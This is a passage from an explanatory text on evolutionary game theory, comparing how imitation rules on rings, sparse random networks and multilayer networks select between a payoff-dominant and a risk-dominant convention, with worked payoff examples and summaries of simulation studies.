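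Eshel and colleagues found the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma. An altruist gives up a total of C from its own payoff to add 1 to each of its two neighbours' payoffs, while an egoist gives nothing. Egoists get a higher payoff whatever their neighbours do, so best responders would all become egoists. In the form used here, with altruism as P, the game has r = C/2 and t = 1 + C/2. Because t is above 1, it is not a coordination game, but the border condition still applies, and 3r + t < 2 becomes C < 1/2. When C is below 1/2, three adjacent altruists can spread through a population of egoists. On a large ring with rare mistakes, at least 60% of the population are altruists in the states that persist. Imitation on a ring can therefore sustain a strategy that is never a best response, provided that those who use it mostly meet each other.

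P's advance under this rule depends on the fact that a player who compares averages may abandon the strategy that earned the most, a feature Weidenholzer criticises. In his example, two players use the same strategy and earn 1 and 0, while a third uses another strategy and earns 2/3. The shared strategy averages only 1/2, so the player who earned 1 switches. Similarly, the R-player at the border in the example above earns 1.1, more than either neighbour, but changes to P because another R-player's low payoff pulls down R's average. Weidenholzer considers copying the highest earner more realistic, citing decision experiments by Barron and Erev in which high recent payoffs attracted people even when the expected return was low. If he is right, the averaging rule gives little reason to expect P to survive among people who meet only two others.

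## A ring with wider neighbourhoods

On the ring with k = 1, P cannot advance because an R-player next to a block of P-players sees only the outermost one, who earns little. A wider interaction range lets the R-player see further into the block, but it also gives each player more partners, so P-players need a larger block around them to earn much. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer found that P can be the only long-run equilibrium when interactions are "neither global nor limited to the immediate neighbors".

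A range of two is already enough in the running example (r = 0.7, t = 0.4). Each player now has four partners and sees the same four people. Suppose four adjacent players on an all-R ring switch to P by mistake:

```
plays    R    R    R    P    P    P    P    R    R    R
earns   2.8  2.5  2.2  2.0  3.0  3.0  2.0  2.2  2.5  2.8
```

The R-player beside the block copies P because it sees a P-player two places away earning 3.0, while the best-paid R-player it can see earns 2.8. The next R-player along sees only one P-player, the outermost, who earns 2.0, so it keeps R. All four P-players keep P because each sees a P-player in the middle of the block earning 3.0.

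If everyone revises in every round, the block therefore grows by one player on each side per round, and it takes over a ring of 100 players in 48 rounds without another mistake. Each new P-player's payoff first falls from 2.2 to 2.0, then rises to 3 a round later and 4 the round after that. A best responder would not switch to P, because switching lowers its payoff at first.

### How wide the neighbourhoods must be

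The same calculation works for any k. In a block of 2k P-players, each of the two in the middle has 2k − 1 partners inside the block and one outside it, and so earns 2k − 1. The nearer of these two is k places from the R-player beside the block, which is as far as that R-player can see.

That R-player also sees itself and k other R-players on its far side. The one j places further from the block has k − j partners who play P and k + j who play R, and so earns

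(k − j)t + (k + j)r.

When r is larger than t, this total rises with distance from the block. It is k(r + t) for the R-player at the border and 2kr for the furthest one in view, who has only R-playing partners. The R-player at the border therefore switches if 2k − 1 > 2kr, which means

k > 1 / (2(1 − r)).

No R-player can earn more than 2kr, so the block keeps growing whatever the rest of the population plays. In the running example, k must exceed 1.67, so k = 2 is enough. If r is 0.9, k must be at least 6, because P's payoff advantage is smaller and, with few partners, a single R-playing partner cancels it.

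Weidenholzer's survey gives a different condition for the same result, k ≥ 1/(2 − r − t). It comes from comparing 2k − 1 with k(r + t), which is what the R-player at the border earns. But an imitator copies the highest earner in view, and when r is larger than t, the R-players further from the block earn more. The survey's condition is then too weak. With k = 2, r = 0.9 and t = 0.4, it requires only that k be at least 1.43, yet a block of four P-players does not survive:

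```
plays    R    R    R    P    P    P    P    R    R    R
earns   3.6  3.1  2.6  2.0  3.0  3.0  2.0  2.6  3.1  3.6
```

The R-player at the border earns less than 3.0, as the survey's condition requires, but it sees another R-player earning 3.6 and keeps R. The outermost P-players earn even less, and each sees an R-player earning 3.1 and switches. The two remaining P-players then earn 1 each and switch in the next round. Vicario's proof in *Imitation and Local Interactions* compares 2k − 1 with 2kr, and its results imply that all-R is the only long-run equilibrium in this example. For games in which r is larger than t, P is therefore guaranteed to spread when k > 1/(2(1 − r)). The two formulas give the same threshold when r and t are equal, as in the stag hunt with both at 2/3, where k must exceed 1.5.

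When t is larger than r, R-players earn more from P-players than from one another. The R-player at the border is then the best-paid R-player in view, so the survey's formula correctly gives the point at which a block of 2k P-players begins to spread through an all-R ring. P may not reach every player, however, because isolated R-players can persist. With k = 2, r = 0.4 and t = 0.8, a lone R-player among P-players earns 3.2. It keeps R because every P-player it can see has it as a partner and so earns only 3. Its neighbours keep P because each of them can see a P-player earning 4.

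These last R-players also switch to P if 2k − 1 exceeds 2kt, the most an R-player can earn in such a game. This requires k > 1/(2(1 − t)), so k must be at least 3 in this example. In general, the larger of r and t determines how wide the neighbourhoods must be for a block of 2k P-players to take over the ring from any starting state.

### Just below the threshold

Vicario found that, in games with t below r, P can still be selected when the neighbourhoods are slightly too narrow for it to spread by itself. The condition k > 1/(2(1 − r)) is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

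If r < 1 − 1/(2k), which restates the threshold above, all-P is the only long-run equilibrium in a large enough population. If r > 1 − t/(2k − 1), all-R is the only one. In that case the outermost member of a block of 2k P-players sees an R-player earning more than anyone in the block, so P needs 2k + 1 adjacent mistakes to start a lasting block, while R needs fewer. When k = 1, this second condition becomes r + t > 1, which is the definition of risk dominance, so all-R is always the only long-run equilibrium on the narrowest ring.

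Between these two values of r, long blocks of either kind stay where they are until someone makes a mistake at a border. As on the ring with k = 1, the outcome depends on which convention needs fewer simultaneous mistakes to start a lasting block. P needs 2k. R needs a block of 2k + 1, but it can sometimes reach that size from fewer mistakes, if they leave some P-players between them who then copy R. Vicario's conditions for this middle range are:

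| payoffs | long-run equilibrium |
|---|---|
| (2k − 3)r + 3t < 2k − 2 | all-P only |
| (2k − 4)r + 4t > 2k − 2 | all-R only |
| neither | both |

Vicario writes the second bound with 2k − 4 in the denominator, so it is meaningful only for k ≥ 3.

An example with k = 3 and r = 0.85 covers all the cases. P would need k = 4 to spread without help in this game, so only mistakes can move the borders between long blocks. Raising t makes R safer and changes the outcome:

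| t | mistakes to leave all-P | mistakes to leave all-R | long-run equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 7 | at most 6 | all-P |
| 0.52 | 6 | 6 | both |
| 0.60 | at most 5 | 6 | all-R |
| 0.78 | at most 6 | 7 | all-R |

The third row shows how R can gain from scattered mistakes. Suppose five players on an all-P ring switch to R in this arrangement:

```
plays    P    P    R    R    P    P    R    P    P    R    R    P    P
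earns   4.0  4.0  3.85 4.1  3.0  3.0  4.1  3.0  3.0  4.1  3.85 4.0  4.0
```

The two outermost R-players can each see a P-player, just beyond the edge of the drawing, who earns 5, so they go back to P. The other three R-players see no P-player earning more than 4.0, so they keep R. The four P-players located between these three earn 3.0 each and see R-players earning 4.1, so they switch. One round later there are seven adjacent R-players, the smallest R block that lasts in this game. With t = 0.45, the R-players in the same arrangement would earn at most 3.5, and all would return to P.

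At k = 4, t no longer matters as long as it stays below r. Some members of a block of eight P-players earn 7, while R-players earn at most 6.8. Players on a ring of more than 72 settle on P in all four games in the table.

If players who earn little err more often, the higher error rate at all-R helps P, as it does in a well-mixed population. But Vicario points out that where two long blocks meet on the ring, the R-players earn more than the P-players beside them and so err less, which helps R. Vicario leaves open which effect is larger. R's advantage at the borders should matter mainly in this middle range and below it, because above the threshold P can advance without mistakes.

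### How large the population must be

Above the threshold, 2k adjacent mistakes are enough to take the population from all-R, or from any other state, to all-P.

Leaving all-P takes at least N/(2k) mistakes. To see why, consider any 2k adjacent P-players who never err. Each of them can always see one who earns at least 2k − 1, more than any R-player can earn, so they all keep P and the block eventually covers the ring. The population can abandon P only if every stretch of 2k players includes at least one who errs. All-P is therefore the only long-run equilibrium if N/(2k) is larger than 2k, which gives

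N > 4k².

For a ring of 1,000 players in the running example, the two counts are:

| k | mistakes that suffice to reach all-P | fewest mistakes that could end all-P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 250 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 15 | 30 | 34 |
| 16 | 32 | 32 |

The condition holds for every k from 2 to 15. Vicario uses a slightly stricter condition, N > 2k(2k + 1), which holds for the same range with 1,000 players.

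The two requirements on k limit which games the result covers in a population of a given size. The range must be wide enough for P to spread but small compared with the population, and both are possible only if N is larger than 1/(1 − r)². When r is 0.9, the narrowest suitable ring has k = 6 and needs more than 144 players. When r is 0.99, k must be at least 51, and the population must exceed 10,404. The argument therefore does not cover a convention that pays only 1% more than the alternative in a population of a few hundred.

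The condition N > 4k² is sufficient, and both counts behind it are conservative. P often needs fewer than 2k mistakes to spread. At k = 10 in the running example, no R-player can earn more than 14, so a block of 16 P-players, which has members earning 15, is large enough. Ending all-P also usually takes more than one mistake per 2k players. With 100 players and k = 2, the lower bound is 25 mistakes. But if every fourth player switches to R, each of these R-players earns 1.6 and sees P-players earning 3, so all 25 return to P when they next revise.

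Long-run selection can still take a very long time. If each player errs 1% of the time, four given neighbours all err together once in 100 million rounds. With 1,000 players and k = 2, this can happen in 1,000 places, so the wait for P is at most about 100,000 rounds. A larger population shortens this wait, whereas in the well-mixed model it lengthens the wait enormously. At k = 10, a population playing only R would need more than 10^20 rounds to produce enough P-players in one place by mistake. The ring still selects P in the formal sense, but a population that has settled on R would not leave it in any realistic period.

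When coin tosses set the initial choices of 100 players on a ring with k = 2, however, about 97% of starts contain four adjacent P-players. In the running example, those four are enough for P to take over even if no player makes a mistake. A ring with k = 1 almost always stays divided from the same kind of start.

With wider neighbourhoods, blocks of 2k P-players are rare at the start, but imitation can create them. Suppose everyone revises at once and one P-player earns more than anyone else within 2k places. All 2k of its partners then copy it, because none of them can see anyone more than 2k places away from it. This makes a block of 2k + 1 P-players, which spreads if k is above the threshold. At k = 10, any P-player with at least 15 P-playing partners out of 20 earns more than any R-player can. A random start with 1,000 players produces about ten such P-players on average, usually close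 together, so most starts should lead to P.

### Why very wide neighbourhoods bring R back

For P to spread, P-players in the middle of a block must earn much more than those at the edge, and R-players near the edge must be able to see those in the middle. As k grows, neighbourhoods overlap more and the differences in earnings among P-players shrink relative to the total number of partners.

On a ring of 100 players with k = 49, each player meets everyone except the person directly opposite. The total earnings of any two P-players can differ by at most 1, wherever they stand. No P-player is protected from the R-players elsewhere on the ring, and the game is almost the same as in a well-mixed population, which selects R.

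Widening the neighbourhoods also raises the number of simultaneous mistakes needed to start the spread of P, well before the network is complete. A block of P-players must have more than 2kr + 1 members to spread through a long stretch of R-players, so the number of mistakes needed grows in proportion to k. With r = 0.7, it is always roughly 70% of the number of partners each player has, which is a handful of players on a narrow ring but a large part of the population on a very wide one.

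A random start also becomes less favourable to P. When half the players use each strategy, a P-player earns k on average and an R-player earns k(r + t). In the running example R's average lead is therefore 0.1k, which grows in proportion to the number of partners. The typical random variation in a P-player's earnings grows only with the square root of that number:

| k | R's average lead | standard deviation of a P-player's earnings |
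|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 40 | 14.1 |

At k = 10, a P-player with a few more P-playing partners than average can easily be the highest earner in the area. At k = 400, a P-player would need almost three standard deviations more P-playing partners than average to match a typical R-player. On a ring of 1,000 players, such wide neighbourhoods also overlap so much that there are few separate chances for a P-player to do this. R's lead is proportional to r + t − 1, so R should return at a smaller k when it is more strongly risk-dominant.

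Neither calculation gives an exact value of k at which selection changes from P to R. For 1,000 players, the proof that P wins holds only up to k = 15, but P spreads in the same way at k = 16.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi studied cases the proof does not cover in *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (2020), using more than 100,000 simulations of imitators on a ring. Simulations run for a limited time with a positive mistake rate, so they measure how far a population coordinates on P rather than which convention is the long-run equilibrium.

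P prevailed for many combinations of population size and interaction range that violate the size condition. Its success declined gradually as the combinations violated the condition by more. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which both counts of mistakes are conservative and the advantage of a lucky cluster fades slowly as neighbourhoods widen. In the 1.12 million simulations by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, there was likewise less coordination on P with a wider interaction range and more with a larger population.

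## Sparse random networks

On a ring, P spreads from blocks of adjacent players whose partners are mostly inside the block. A sparse random network has no such blocks, because two partners seldom have another partner in common. Imitators can still settle on P there, without needing mistakes to start its spread. Raducha and San Miguel showed this in simulations that compared best response, proportional imitation and imitate-the-best on the same networks.

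### How the simulations worked

Most of the runs used random regular networks of 1,000 players, with the two conventions initially split half and half at random. Players revised one at a time and made no mistakes. Everyone first played all their partners once to get an initial payoff. Each time the program picked a player to revise, that player then played its partners again and recorded the new total.

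Raducha and San Miguel warn that giving every player the same initial payoff, such as zero, can change the results considerably. Later payoffs can also be out of date, because the program updates a player's recorded total only when it picks that player. For example, the neighbours of a player who has just copied P still see the total that player earned with R.

Under imitate-the-best, most runs ended in a frozen state, in which no player would change strategy. A theorem in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) helps to explain this. It covers imitators who see current payoffs and choose between two strategies, each of which earns at least as much against itself as against the other. With a suitable rule for ties, such a population is certain to stop changing eventually, whatever random order the players revise in. P always meets the payoff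 condition, and R meets it when r is at least t, as in the running example (r = 0.7, t = 0.4).

The theorem does not determine whether the population stops at P, at R or somewhere in between. In these simulations, that depends on the game and how many partners each player has.

### P beyond the risk-dominance line

The number of partners did not affect which convention won under best response or proportional imitation. At degrees of 8, 32, 128 and 999 (the complete network), the winning convention changed from P to R at the risk-dominance line, r + t = 1, matching the mean-field prediction.

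Under imitate-the-best, sparse networks reached P well beyond that line. The advantage shrank as the degree rose and vanished in the complete network.

The most detailed results come from games with T = −1 in Raducha and San Miguel's units, which are the games with payoffs 2, −b, 0 and 1 in another form. Lowering S, a P-player's payoff against R, makes P riskier:

| S | r | t | share of P-playing partners at which P becomes the better reply |
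|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| −2.33 (running example) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 54% |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 60% |
| −4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 67% |

At S = −3, a well-mixed population that starts half and half goes straight to R. With 1,000 imitators on random regular networks, the outcome depended on the degree:

| partners per player | outcome at S = −3 |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | frozen mix of P and R |
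| 4 to about 20 | all P in every run |
| about 20 to 55 | all P in some runs; in others, all R or a frozen mix with at most half playing P |
| about 55 to 100 | all R or a frozen mix |
| about 100 and above | all R in every run |

At S = −4 and below, populations did not settle on P at any degree. As the degree rose, they went directly from frozen mixtures to R. Raducha and San Miguel therefore call the payoff-dominant outcome "fragile". It requires a game not too far beyond the risk-dominance line and a network that is neither very sparse nor too dense.

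They also measured the transition point, the value of S at which populations switch from R to P, for many degrees. Up to a degree of about 250, its absolute value is proportional to the degree raised to the power −0.17, so doubling the number of partners brings it about 11% closer to zero. Beyond 250, the transition point approaches the risk-dominance line at −2, which it reaches when everybody plays everybody.

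The same relation shows how sensitive the maximum degree is to the game. Solving it for the degree gives an exponent of −5.88, so if S becomes 10% more negative, the largest degree at which P wins falls by more than 40%. (The paper prints this exponent without the minus sign, but P's range shrinks as S becomes more negative, so the sign must be negative.)

These results do not depend much on population size. The transition points for 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 players follow the same curve up to a degree of about 250, and larger networks show less variation between runs. In this range, the transition point depends on the number of partners rather than their share of the population. The curves separate only in denser networks, because each must reach −2 at its own maximum degree.

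*Evolutionary game theory*, an earlier study of stag hunts, gives some support at low degrees. It examined imitate-the-best on random networks in which everyone had 4, 6 or 8 partners, and found that the network had a marked influence, which grew with the degree. Raducha and San Miguel report that their results for stag hunts on sparse networks agree with this study. The study also found that changing the initial share of cooperators from one half to one third did not move the boundary between outcomes under imitate-the-best, although it did under proportional imitation. This suggests that P's success does not require an exactly even start, but it does not cover starts in which P is rare.

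On Erdős–Rényi networks, the shift in P's favour was slightly smaller and the change between conventions was more gradual. Part of this difference may come from the units of payoff, which affect whom players copy when they have different numbers of partners. At S = −3, average payoffs at the start are negative, so players with few partners tend to have the highest totals. In the normalised units used here, players with many partners would have the highest totals instead.

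### Why very sparse networks freeze

Raducha and San Miguel also simulated a game with two equally good conventions, to study coordination without a conflict between payoff and risk. Players earn 1 when they match and 0 when they do not, so r = 1 and t = 0. Imitators on sparse networks still often failed to settle on one convention.

With 1,000 players and up to 8 partners each, nearly all runs froze with the two strategies in roughly equal numbers. At 9 partners, some runs ended with about 80% of players on the same strategy. Full coordination appeared in individual runs at 15 partners, but even at 60 some runs still froze before reaching it. The average time until a run froze was longest at 9 partners, which the paper takes as the start of coordination.

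Under the other two rules, coordination requires far fewer partners, beginning at 4 whatever the population size. Best responders sometimes froze at odd degrees up to 11, but the effect of odd degrees disappeared on Erdős–Rényi networks.

Under imitate-the-best, the degree needed for coordination rises slowly with population size. Raducha and San Miguel simulated populations of 500 to 16,000 and found that the increase fits either a logarithm or a power law with exponent 0.1, with the logarithm fitting slightly better. Under the power law, going from 1,000 players to a million would only double the required degree, from about 9 to about 18.

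A simple argument, which is not in the paper, suggests why the threshold lies near 9. Suppose a player and all of that player's partners start with the same strategy. The central player earns d, the most anyone can earn, and the partners all see this. If a partner has a neighbour who uses the other strategy, the two do not match, so that neighbour earns at most d − 1. No one in the group therefore ever switches.

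The chance that all d partners match a given player is 1 in 2^d. A random start with 1,000 players contains the following average numbers of these groups:

| partners per player | permanent groups at the start |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.03 |

At 9 partners per player, each convention has one group on average. In sparser networks, both conventions usually have permanent groups from the start, so neither can take over. Doubling the population doubles the number of groups, and adding one partner per player halves it, so the count also implies that the threshold number of partners grows logarithmically with population. Between 1,000 and 16,000 players, the threshold would rise by 4 partners, compared with 3 under the power law.

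The count includes only groups present at the start, but imitation can create others when all of a successful player's partners copy that player. This is probably why some runs froze even at degrees where a random start almost never contains a permanent group.

González Casado, Sánchez and San Miguel (2023), in *Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection*, explain small surviving groups in a similar way. They simulated networks of 1,000 players who had 30 partners on average and could replace some of them. When replacements were rare, most runs ended in full coordination, but in others a group of about 50 players kept the opposite strategy. They attribute such a group to one high earner, the roughly 30 partners who copy that player, and other players nearby who use the same strategy.

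### Why P needs fewer partners than coordination between equals

When P pays more than R, groups of R-players are easier to dissolve. A P-player in the middle of a matching group earns d, but an R-player in the same position earns only dr. If the surrounding players use P, a P-player next to the group may have just one R-playing partner and therefore earn d − 1. The R-player who connects the two sees both payoffs and switches if

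d − 1 > dr, which means d > 1/(1 − r).

The same inequality, with d = 2k, sets the minimum width of neighbourhoods on the ring when r is larger than t. At S = −3, where r is 0.75, a group of R-players around a fully matched R-player is permanent if everyone has 2 or 3 partners. With 4 partners, the R-player and the P-player earn the same, and with more than 4, the P-player earns more. The simulations froze with 2 or 3 partners and reached P with 4 or more.

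When the two conventions are equal, r is 1 and no degree satisfies the inequality. Imitators may therefore need 9 or more partners to begin coordinating on one of them, although 4 are enough for them to coordinate on P when it pays more.

The inequality may also explain why there is no P-only range at S = −4. With r = 0.8, P-players outearn the middle of an R group only if everyone has more than 5 partners. If the measured power law extends to this game, the largest degree at which P could win is roughly 4 to 8. That leaves few or no degrees that meet both conditions.

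This argument compares only the best positions on each side and assumes that a P-player next to an R group has no other R-playing partners. It shows when R groups can resist P, but not that P will always win above the minimum degree. The upper limit has a different cause, already present in the random starting state.

### Why P-players stand out in a sparse network

As on the ring, R-players earn more on average at a random start, but a P-player can still be the highest earner in view. P-players are more likely to be the highest earner because their earnings vary more. In the running example, replacing one R-playing partner with a P-playing one raises a P-player's total by 1 and lowers an R-player's by only 0.3. A P-player with many P-playing partners can therefore earn far more than average, while even the luckiest R-player earns only a little more than average.

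The following calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the published work, shows how this advantage depends on degree. The number of P-players among a player's d partners has an average of d/2 and a standard deviation of √d/2. Earnings at the start are therefore:

| | average | standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P-player | d/2 | √d/2 |
| R-player | d(r + t)/2 | \|r − t\|√d/2 |

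An imitator sees about d/2 partners of each kind. Let c be the expected maximum of d/2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best P-player in view then earns about c standard deviations more than the average P-player, and the same goes for the best R-player. P's best performer earns more if

d/2 + c√d/2 > d(r + t)/2 + c|r − t|√d/2,

which simplifies to

r + t − 1 < (c/√d)(1 − |r − t|).

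The left side measures how far the game lies beyond the risk-dominance line. On the right side, c increases with the number of partners, because a larger group tends to contain a more extreme member. But c increases much more slowly than √d, so the right side shrinks as the network becomes denser.

In the running example, the left side is 0.1 and the best-paid partners in view earn:

| partners per player (d) | c | best P-player | best R-player | right side of the inequality |
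|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.03 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 2.59 | 145.4 | 143.6 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 2.82 | 281.5 | 284.5 | 0.09 |

With 8 partners, the average P-player earns 4 and the average R-player earns 4.4, but the best P-player in view earns about 0.6 more than the best R-player. The best P-player still earns more with 100 or 250 partners, but the best R-player overtakes it at about 360 and is ahead at 500.

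Best responders ignore this variation because they don't look at what others earn. Proportional imitators look at the earnings of only one random partner, who is usually not the highest earner.

### Comparing the estimate with the simulations

For games with T = −1, the inequality puts the transition point at S = −2/(1 − c/√d). The published exponent describes how the simulated transition point changes with degree, and three other results narrow down where it lies. At S = −3, populations switch between about 20 and 55 partners. With 8 partners, the transition point cannot be below about −4, since P never wins there. With 250 partners, it cannot be above −2. Together with the power law, these imply the ranges in the last column:

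| partners per player | estimated transition point | range implied by the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | −4.0 to −3.6 |
| 100 | −2.6 | −2.6 to −2.3 |
| 250 | −2.4 | −2.2 to −2.0 |
| 500 | −2.3 | −2.2 to −2.0 |

The estimate correctly falls as degree rises and is roughly the right size, but between 8 and 250 partners it falls only about half as fast as the power law. It favors P too little in very sparse networks and too much in dense ones. For the running example, the simulations imply that P wins up to a limit of between 100 and 190 partners, well short of the estimated 360.

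The calculation is inaccurate in dense networks partly because it treats players' earnings as independent. When each player has 500 partners in a population of 1,000, two players share about 250 partners, so their earnings can't differ as much as the formula assumes. Correcting for this reduces the spread at 500 partners by about 30% and moves the switch in the running example from 360 to about 245 partners. The correction makes almost no difference in sparse networks.

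The estimate also covers only the first comparison. When neighbours copy a successful P-player, that player gains P-playing partners and earns more, up to d. An R-player whom others copy can earn at most dr in the running example. This feedback may explain why P does better at 8 partners than the estimate suggests. The normal distribution is also a crude approximation with only 8 partners, about four of each kind.

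Finally, the calculation compares expected maximums, but the actual best performers differ between players' neighbourhoods. Near the transition, some imitators see a P-player earning the most and others see an R-player. The estimate cannot be used to predict whether such a population will reach P, reach R or freeze. At S = −3, the simulations produced all three outcomes over a wide range of degrees.

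### Learning from one group and playing with another

San Miguel's group has also studied populations in which players learn from different people than they play with. Lugo and San Miguel (2014), in *Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network*, give the example of parents who play a coordination game with children but learn from other parents, while the children learn from other children. The simulations had 1,000 players in each group, with random links within and between the groups.

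The game had payoffs 2, −b, 0 and 1, so R was risk-dominant when b exceeded 1. In complete networks, the most likely shared convention changed from P to R at about b = 1. With an average of 500 links per player of each kind, P remained likely up to a higher b, and with 100 links it remained likely up to a still higher b. With 10 links, both groups coordinated on P for every b tested between 0.5 and 2. The game with b = 2 is the same as the one with S = −3, in which 10 partners also led to P on a single network.

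The update rule differs from imitate-the-best, however, and it favours P directly. Players are dissatisfied if they earn less than 2 per meeting. They have doubts if the share of the people they learn from who use the other strategy exceeds a threshold, which was 70% in the main runs. A player who is dissatisfied and has doubts switches strategy without comparing payoffs. A player who is only dissatisfied or only has doubts copies the best performer in their own group if that person earns more.

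R-players are always dissatisfied because R never earns more than 1 per meeting, so they switch whenever more than 70% of the people they learn from play P. A P-player stays with P even when more than 70% of the people they learn from play R, provided that everyone they play with uses P. Lugo and San Miguel attribute the strong effect of sparse links to these forced switches by R-players, since such lopsided neighbourhoods are more common when each player sees few others. Their results agree with those for single networks but are weaker evidence about copying successful players.

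Sparse links also helped the two groups agree. When the two conventions were equally good, complete networks ended about half the time with each group united on a different convention. On random networks with 10 links of each kind, the groups always reached the same convention if players tolerated being in a minority. In *Local connectivity effects in learning and coordination dynamics in a two-layer network*, Lugo, González-Avella and San Miguel (2020) identified thresholds for the average number of links below which the groups no longer settle on different conventions.

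### Playing two different games

In *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, Raducha and San Miguel modeled two networks, or layers, with a different game in each. One layer might represent work and the other home. P was risk-dominant in the first game and R in the second, by equal margins. Players who belonged to both layers had to use the same strategy in each. Their share, called the overlap, ranged from 0 to 100%.

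With no overlap, each layer settled on its own risk-dominant strategy, but with enough overlap the two layers reached the same convention. Under best response, P and R won equally often, as might be expected because the games favoured opposite strategies equally. Under proportional imitation on networks with 8 partners per player, both layers always settled on P over a range of intermediate overlaps.

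Imitate-the-best also produced a range in which only P won, even though its simulations used complete networks of 500 players. Connecting layers with opposed games can therefore help P in some way other than through the variation in earnings on a sparse network. In one of the two families of games studied, this happened only when the games were different enough. When every player belonged to both layers, P and R won equally often if the games were similar, and R won more often as the games became more different.

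These results are harder to interpret because, when a shared player revises in one layer, the program copies both the new strategy and the latest payoff to the other layer. Neighbours there may therefore compare payoffs from two different games. Adding a constant to all the payoffs in one game makes no difference within that layer, but it could change these comparisons and perhaps the outcome. P's advantage under the two imitation rules may depend partly on the units used for each game's payoffs.

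### Replacing partners

González Casado and colleagues returned to a single game but let players change their partners. A player whose partner used the other strategy dropped that partner with a certain probability and linked to a random member of the population, who might be no better. The main simulations used Erdős–Rényi networks with an average of 30 partners per player.

With fixed partners, the results matched the earlier work. Replacing partners widened the range of games in which P won under both rules.

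In one game, equivalent to r and t both at about 0.57, proportional imitators with fixed partners always chose R. As the probability of replacing a partner rose, they chose P in some runs and then in all of them. González Casado and colleagues suggest that replacing partners gives P-players time to find one another before they copy successful neighbours who play R. Once connected, P-players earn more and others copy them.

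When the probability of replacement was too high, P-players and R-players cut their links to each other so quickly that the network split into separate groups, each with its own convention. The further a game was beyond the risk-dominance line, the higher the probability of replacement had to be for P to win. In games with T = 0.5, R is risk-dominant when S is below −0.5, and when S was below about −1.5, proportional imitators never all settled on P because the network split first.

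## Which kinds of imitation favour the payoff-dominant convention

Whether a population reaches P depends on how its members copy successful players. Raducha and San Miguel found that, on the same fixed random networks, imitate-the-best reached P in many games where R is risk-dominant, whereas proportional imitation never did.

A player who imitates the best looks at several neighbours at once and responds only to the highest payoff, so one exceptional neighbour can outweigh many ordinary ones. A proportional imitator looks at only one neighbour. Biologists have studied rules in which players look at several neighbours but respond only slightly to what each one earns. Their results show how much looking at several neighbours matters when players don't respond only to the highest payoff.

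### Imitation when the game matters only a little

In 2006, Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, analysed imitation under weak selection. A player's fitness, which determines how likely others are to copy them, is 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the game matters. Weak selection means that w is close to zero, so the game is one small influence among many. They compared four rules:

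| rule | what happens at each step |
|---|---|
| death-birth | a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, with probability proportional to the neighbours' fitness |
| imitation updating | the same, except that the player's own strategy and fitness also count |
| birth-death | the whole population supplies one player, with probability proportional to fitness, and a random neighbour takes on that player's strategy |
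| pairwise comparison | a random player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff lead |

The names come from models of reproduction, but Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that death-birth updating also describes social learning. In that reading, the player who dies represents someone who has decided to reconsider their strategy.

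Under these rules, payoffs only weakly affect whom a player copies, as player F from the first drawing shows. F plays R and earns 1.8. Its neighbour A plays P and earns 2.0, while its neighbours B and C play R and earn 1.8 and 1.5. Under imitate-the-best, F copies A for certain. Under death-birth with w = 0.1, F copies A with probability 34.1%, compared with 33.3% if payoffs had no influence. Even with w = 1, the probability is only 38%.

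### One number for the network and the rule

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, showed that under weak selection a single number, the structure coefficient σ, captures how the network and the update rule affect the choice between two strategies. In the notation used here, selection favours P when

σ(1 − r) > t.

With σ = 1, this is the condition for P to be risk-dominant. A larger σ gives more weight to what players earn against others using the same strategy, which helps P because P-players earn more from each other than R-players do. The value of σ does not depend on the payoffs, but it can depend on the network, the rule, the population size and the mutation rate, which is the probability that a player adopts a random strategy instead of copying.

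In large populations with rare mutations, the values are:

| rule | σ | the running example favours P when |
|---|---|---|
| death-birth | (d + 1)/(d − 1) | d is below 7 |
| imitation updating | (d + 3)/(d + 1) | d is below 5 |
| birth-death or pairwise comparison | 1 | never |
| any of these, well mixed | 1 | never |

In the running example, r = 0.7 and t = 0.4, so P is favoured only if σ exceeds 0.4/0.3, or 4/3. σ is exactly 4/3 with seven partners under death-birth updating and with five under imitation updating, so P is favoured only with fewer partners than that. For other games, the limit is (1 + t − r)/(r + t − 1) partners under death-birth updating and two lower under imitation updating.

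Tarnita and colleagues do not list the value of σ for imitation updating, but it follows from their method. They show that σ equals (q + 1)/(q − 1), where q is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation in a simple prisoner's dilemma. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that q is d under death-birth updating and d + 2 under imitation updating. The paper's separate inequalities for general games give the same two values of σ.

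These derivations rely on pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy but ignores larger patterns. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) later proved formulas of the same form for death-birth and birth-death updating in a class of spatial models.

"Favours" here means only that P-players make up more than half of the population on average over a very long run. In the running example, with 100 players, four partners each, death-birth updating, w = 0.01 and very rare mutations, the population spends about 53% of its time at all-P and 47% at all-R. A single P-player among R-players is less likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no influence. P is still favoured because a single R-player among P-players is even less likely to take over.

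Small populations are slightly less favourable to P. For N players with d partners each, death-birth gives

σ = ((d + 1)N − 4d) / ((d − 1)N).

If each player has six partners, the running example therefore favours P only if there are more than 72 players. Frequent mutations can also lower σ. In Tarnita and colleagues' simulations of a ring of five players with two partners each, σ was 1.27 at a mutation rate of 20%, compared with a theoretical value of 1.4 when mutations are rare.

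### Why it matters whom a player compares

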